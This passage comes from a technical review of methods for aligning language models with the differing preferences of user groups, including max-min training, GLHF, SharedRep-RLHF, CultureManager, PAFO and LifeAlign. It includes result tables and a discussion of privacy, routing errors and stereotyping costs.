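A less obvious problem is that Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between a group's scores. To say which group has the lowest reward, someone must also decide where each group's zero lies. Take the earlier case in which own plans leads by 1.10 points for A and trails by 3.89 for B. With no KL penalty, the choice of zero decides everything:

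| Answer that scores zero | How often max-min gives "own plans" |
|---|---|
| The arrangement, for both groups | 0% |
| Own plans, for both groups | 100% |
| Neither (zero is midway between the two) | 50% |
| Whichever answer the group likes less | 78% |

Mukherjee and colleagues offer a proof that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy chooses least decisively between answers. But subtracting ten points from all of one group's scores can make that group the worst off without changing its ideal policy, so the result can't hold unless the groups' scores share a zero point.

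Other methods apply the same idea to the training loss by minimising the largest group loss. Brodkey and colleagues object that this can leave the other groups with losses far above the lowest they could reach. Suppose A's raters split 60 to 40 on a typical pair and B's split 95 to 5. Even a perfect model of A's choices has an average loss of 0.67, while a perfect model of B's has 0.20. If B's loss is 0.60, it could still fall by up to 0.40, but training keeps focusing on A because A's loss is larger.

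### A guarantee for every group

Brodkey and colleagues instead compare what each group gets with the best it could have had. They consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. A lottery is a fixed set of probabilities for giving each answer, and a group's distortion is

(average benefit from the group's own best lottery) / (average benefit from the answers it gets)

A distortion of 1.25 means that the best lottery would have given the group 25% more.

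Their algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps one lottery per group. It answers each user with a weighted mixture of the lotteries of all the groups that user belongs to, and a single comparison from that user updates all of them. With high probability, and for every group at once, no fixed lottery would beat the resulting policy by more than a small margin in head-to-head comparisons. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, this also limits distortion. As data accumulate, the limit approaches

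(b / 2) × (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

Here benefits run from 0 to 1, and b measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. The limit is 1.08 at b = 1, 2.07 at b = 4 and 5.0 at b = 10. The guarantee gets weaker as choices get more reliable, because if someone always picks the better answer, their choices don't show how much better it is. Brodkey and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on this guarantee in the worst case. But the limit falls to about 1 when nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer.

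The method requires developers to name the groups in advance, to know which ones each user belongs to, both in training and when the system answers, and to have a fixed list of answers to the prompt. That setup is closer to choosing among prepared replies than to training a chat model. The guarantee also needs a lot of data. With four answers, six groups and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 190,000 comparisons from a group's members to keep the margin below 0.1.

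The experiments are much smaller and more encouraging. One used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison from each person in the training set. Across six overlapping groups, defined by attributes such as age and coffee expertise, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a single lottery trained on everyone. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so training on everyone was worse for that group than no training. In the other test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.07 with GLHF, 1.36 with the single lottery and 1.74 with random answers. In both tests, choices always followed the ratings, which makes b infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee for either.

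### Shared features, separate weights

Separate reward models work badly for a group with few raters. SharedRep-RLHF, Mukherjee and colleagues' own method, lets such a group borrow from everyone's data:

r_u(y) = φ(y) · B w_u

φ(y) is a list of features that the network computes from the prompt and response. The matrix B combines these features into K traits, such as brevity, and developers fit it on all groups' comparisons. The weights w_u say how much group u cares about each trait. They can't be negative and must sum to 1, so with two traits a small group's data have to settle only one number of its own.

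The team tested this with simulated groups. In the first task, a model completed film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score was based 70% on positivity and 30% on brevity. In the second, a model solved school mathematics problems. Correctness made up 20% of each group's score, and the other 80% was brevity for the majority and detailed, step-by-step explanation for the minority. The table shows the minority's average score after max-min training with each kind of reward model.

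| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the groups' true scores gave 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

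Borrowing from the majority's data always helped with reviews, where the minority also wanted what the model learned from that data. In mathematics, it helped the smallest minorities and hurt the larger ones. Perhaps the model can't learn a group's taste from 1% of the data, so borrowed knowledge of correctness helps. With 20%, it may be able to learn that taste, and borrowing pulls it towards brevity. This doesn't explain why the shared model's score mostly fell as the minority supplied more data. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of the pattern.

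The formula shows how borrowing could import the majority's view. Suppose there are two traits, and A's plentiful data determine that they are "clear writing" and "puts the daughter's plans first". B can't give the second trait a negative weight, so it can only ignore it. B needs its own trait for putting the family first, and only B's raters can supply the data for that. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks with the total amount of data, regardless of the group's size. But the bound can't hold for every group, because nothing would determine the weights of a group that supplied no comparisons.

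### Separate modules and a router

A system can also keep separate weights for each group, as SCPO does with one reward model per country. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CultureManager, which trains one LoRA adapter per culture and leaves the underlying model frozen. GPT-4o writes web searches about the culture and the task, then turns the results into about 1,000 labelled examples per culture. For each incoming text, a router uses the underlying model to identify the most relevant culture and switches on that culture's adapter, or none if no culture fits.

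The tasks were to detect content such as hate speech, gender bias and spam in five languages. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of offending texts a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. For comparison, the team also tuned models on World Values Survey answers and on an expanded version of that data, using either one culture or all five.

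| | Survey, one culture | Survey, all five | Expanded survey, one culture | Expanded survey, all five | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 43.0 | 37.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 49.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 23.0 | 23.6 | 31.8 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 49.8 | 45.4 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 52.6 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 61.7 |

The results give mixed support to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that cultures interfere with each other. Pooling lowered scores in four of five cultures with the plain survey data but raised them in three of five with the expanded data. Pooling also gives a model five times as many examples, so the benefit of more data may have hidden some harm from mixing cultures.

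CultureManager beat every survey-trained model, but part of its lead has little to do with culture. Its largest advantage, in Chinese, came almost entirely from spam detection, where it scored 63.5 and the pooled expanded-survey model scored 37.3. The two were level on gender bias. CultureManager's training on examples of the task better explains the spam result. When the team trained a single model on all of CultureManager's data instead of training separate adapters, scores fell more than they had with survey data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the mixture of task formats, so the drop doesn't measure conflict between norms alone.

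### Two specialists in one reward model

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, train two reward models and then combine them into one. They first train a personalised reward model on all users, with a learned code for each user and some of that user's past choices as input. They then train a copy further on minority users only. Finally, they train a single model to reproduce the first model's score gaps on majority users' pairs and the copy's score gaps on minority users' pairs.

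Users here are grouped by type of preference, not by demographics. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. In DSP, it consists of users with one of three preference types, each held by 5% of users. The table shows accuracy in predicting users' choices.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
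|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, extra weight on minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On DSP, the ordinary reward model was far less accurate than chance for the minority, so it was mostly predicting the majority's choice for them. Most of the improvement came from telling the model who the user was. But two other personalised methods were 31% and 34% accurate for the minority, so information about users isn't enough by itself.

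The specialist was trained further on the minority as the last step in a plain training sequence. On DSP, this raised accuracy by 13 points for the minority but lowered it by 29 for the majority. PAFO avoided that loss but kept only 29% of the specialist's gain for the minority on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP. Zhao and colleagues say that no other method they tested helped the minority while preserving accuracy for the majority. Yet giving minority users extra weight improved accuracy for both groups on Personal-LLM. It lowered the majority's accuracy only on DSP, by two points.

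### Adding one country's changes to another's

Instead of choosing between modules, a developer might add them together. The best recent test of this concerns image generation, so it is only indirect evidence about advice or values. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, tuned Stable Diffusion, an image model, on pictures of activities in one country at a time. A country's cultural vector is the change in the model's weights:

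τ = (weights after tuning) − (original weights)

Adding α × τ to the original weights applies the change with a strength set by α. GPT-4o rated the images' faithfulness on a five-point scale. With α = 0.7, the average rating across 16 countries rose from 3.75 to 4.46. For activities that weren't in the training images, it rose only from 3.69 to 3.82.

Combining vectors worked less well. As the team averaged the vectors of more countries, images became less faithful to the countries in the mixture, although average faithfulness across all eight countries in that test generally rose. Adding a penalty during tuning that kept the model's internal activity on other countries' images close to the original reduced this decline.

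Malakouti and colleagues also tested whether other countries' vectors could help a country with none of its own. A plain average of the other 15 scored 3.57, and TIES, a merging method that drops small changes and resolves conflicts in direction among the rest, scored 3.43. Both scores were below the original model's. The team then weighted each country by how closely text descriptions of its clothing, objects, actions and scenes matched those of the missing country, and gave no weight to countries of below-average similarity. With these weights, TIES scored 3.82, slightly above the original model. When people from 11 countries ranked the images, the weighted version's had the best average rank in 10 of those countries.

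### Keeping old preferences while adding new ones

Developers who train on group A's preferences and then group B's can use replay, which mixes some of A's old pairs into B's training. LifeAlign, from Li and colleagues, combines replay with two other safeguards. The first multiplies each pair's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model's implied scores give to the rater's choice, so pairs the model already gets right count less. A pair keeps 1% of its usual loss at p = 0.9 and 81% at p = 0.1. The second, a memory step after each round, removes minor changes to the weights and halves the part of the update that overlaps with earlier rounds' updates.

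Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six datasets, one after another, covering instruction-following, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. A language model gave the responses percentage scores.

| Method | Change on earlier datasets (backward transfer) | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −11.8 | 46.2 |
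| Gradient episodic memory | −10.5 | 45.2 |
| Replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| LifeAlign without the modified loss | 0.0 | 55.6 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six datasets at once | – | 57.0 |

Elastic weight consolidation lost more performance on earlier datasets than plain training did, but it still ended with a higher score because it had initially learned each dataset better. Backward transfer, which measures this loss, can therefore mislead when reported without the final score. In LifeAlign, the memory step accounted for most of the improvement, and the full method matched joint training on all the data. With a Mistral model, it still caused slight forgetting (−1.7), though less than replay did (−3.5).

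The preferences in the six datasets are mostly compatible, and LifeAlign would probably work less well for two groups that disagree. Its modified loss gives the most weight to pairs where the model is confidently wrong, which include pairs where the model firmly holds group A's answer and group B's raters chose the opposite. Replaying A's version of those pairs counteracts this, but it amounts to pooled training. The memory step doesn't distinguish conflicts with earlier updates from agreements, so it also halves updates that reflect preferences the groups share. The replay buffer discards its oldest examples when it is full, so the first group's preferences eventually drop out.

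Gradient projection needs less old data. Sun and colleagues use only small samples of general tasks to periodically recompute which directions to protect. On a Llama model, this raised the average gain from safety training from 19.7% to 33.0%. To protect A's preferences this way, a developer would still need a sample of A's pairs. Projection also can't reconcile the groups on pairs they disagree about.

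### What separation costs

The methods ask for different information about people.

| Method | About raters, in training | About the user, when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min training, SharedRep-RLHF | Their group | Nothing |
| GLHF | All their groups | All their groups |
| CultureManager | The culture of each dataset | A guess from the text |
| PAFO | Type of preference, identity, past choices | Identity, past choices |
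| Replay, LifeAlign | Their old preference pairs | Nothing |

Without information about the user, max-min training can only choose a fairer compromise. To do better than a compromise, a system needs to know or guess something personal about the user. The groups that disagree most over the family shop may differ by religion or politics, which many people would not want a company to record. Storing old pairs raises a similar concern, and Li and colleagues cite privacy as a reason to develop a version without replay. PAFO's final model needs no group label, but it needs a record of the user's choices, which a new user doesn't have.

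Group labels also don't always predict preferences. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts each rater's score by sending the text to different subnetworks depending on the rater's demographics. It beat the alternatives for every demographic group on a large toxicity dataset in which raters disagreed a lot. On safety ratings of chatbot conversations, where demographics predicted little, it did worse than a fine-tuned language model without such routing. Dividing people by an attribute that doesn't shape their preferences leaves less data for each group and no group differences to learn.

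Where an attribute does matter, separating groups can turn a tendency into a stereotype. Malakouti and colleagues also had GPT-4o score how exaggerated the images were, with lower scores being better. The original model scored 2.28. Applying a country's vector at 70% strength reduced this to 2.00, but full fine-tuning on the same synthetic images raised it to 2.39. CultureManager has no such control, and nobody checks the examples GPT-4o writes for it. One example for China describes village parents who put their sons' schooling before their daughters'. A model trained on such examples may wrongly attribute those views to a user who grew up in Shanghai and has never held them.

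Routing can also introduce mistakes. CultureManager's router was more than 95% accurate on most tasks, but a user's culture is easier to infer from a comment in Turkish than from many messages in English. Suppose the right module satisfies 80% of a group's users, the wrong one 30%, and a shared model 60%. Separate modules then satisfy more users than the shared model only if the router is right more than 60% of the time. The shared model is still better for users whom the router often sends to the wrong module.

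People who belong to several groups are the hardest case. The daughter may be a young, religious woman from B, and ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations. GLHF avoids learning each combination separately, and its data requirements grow only slowly with the number of groups. But its guarantee covers averages over the groups that developers have named. If they haven't named "women in B" as a group, a policy can serve women well on average, and B well on average, while serving women in B badly. Naming every combination soon leaves too few people in each. The toxicity dataset that Xu and colleagues used has an unusually large pool of 17,172 raters, but they fall into 2,535 demographic combinations, or about seven raters for each.
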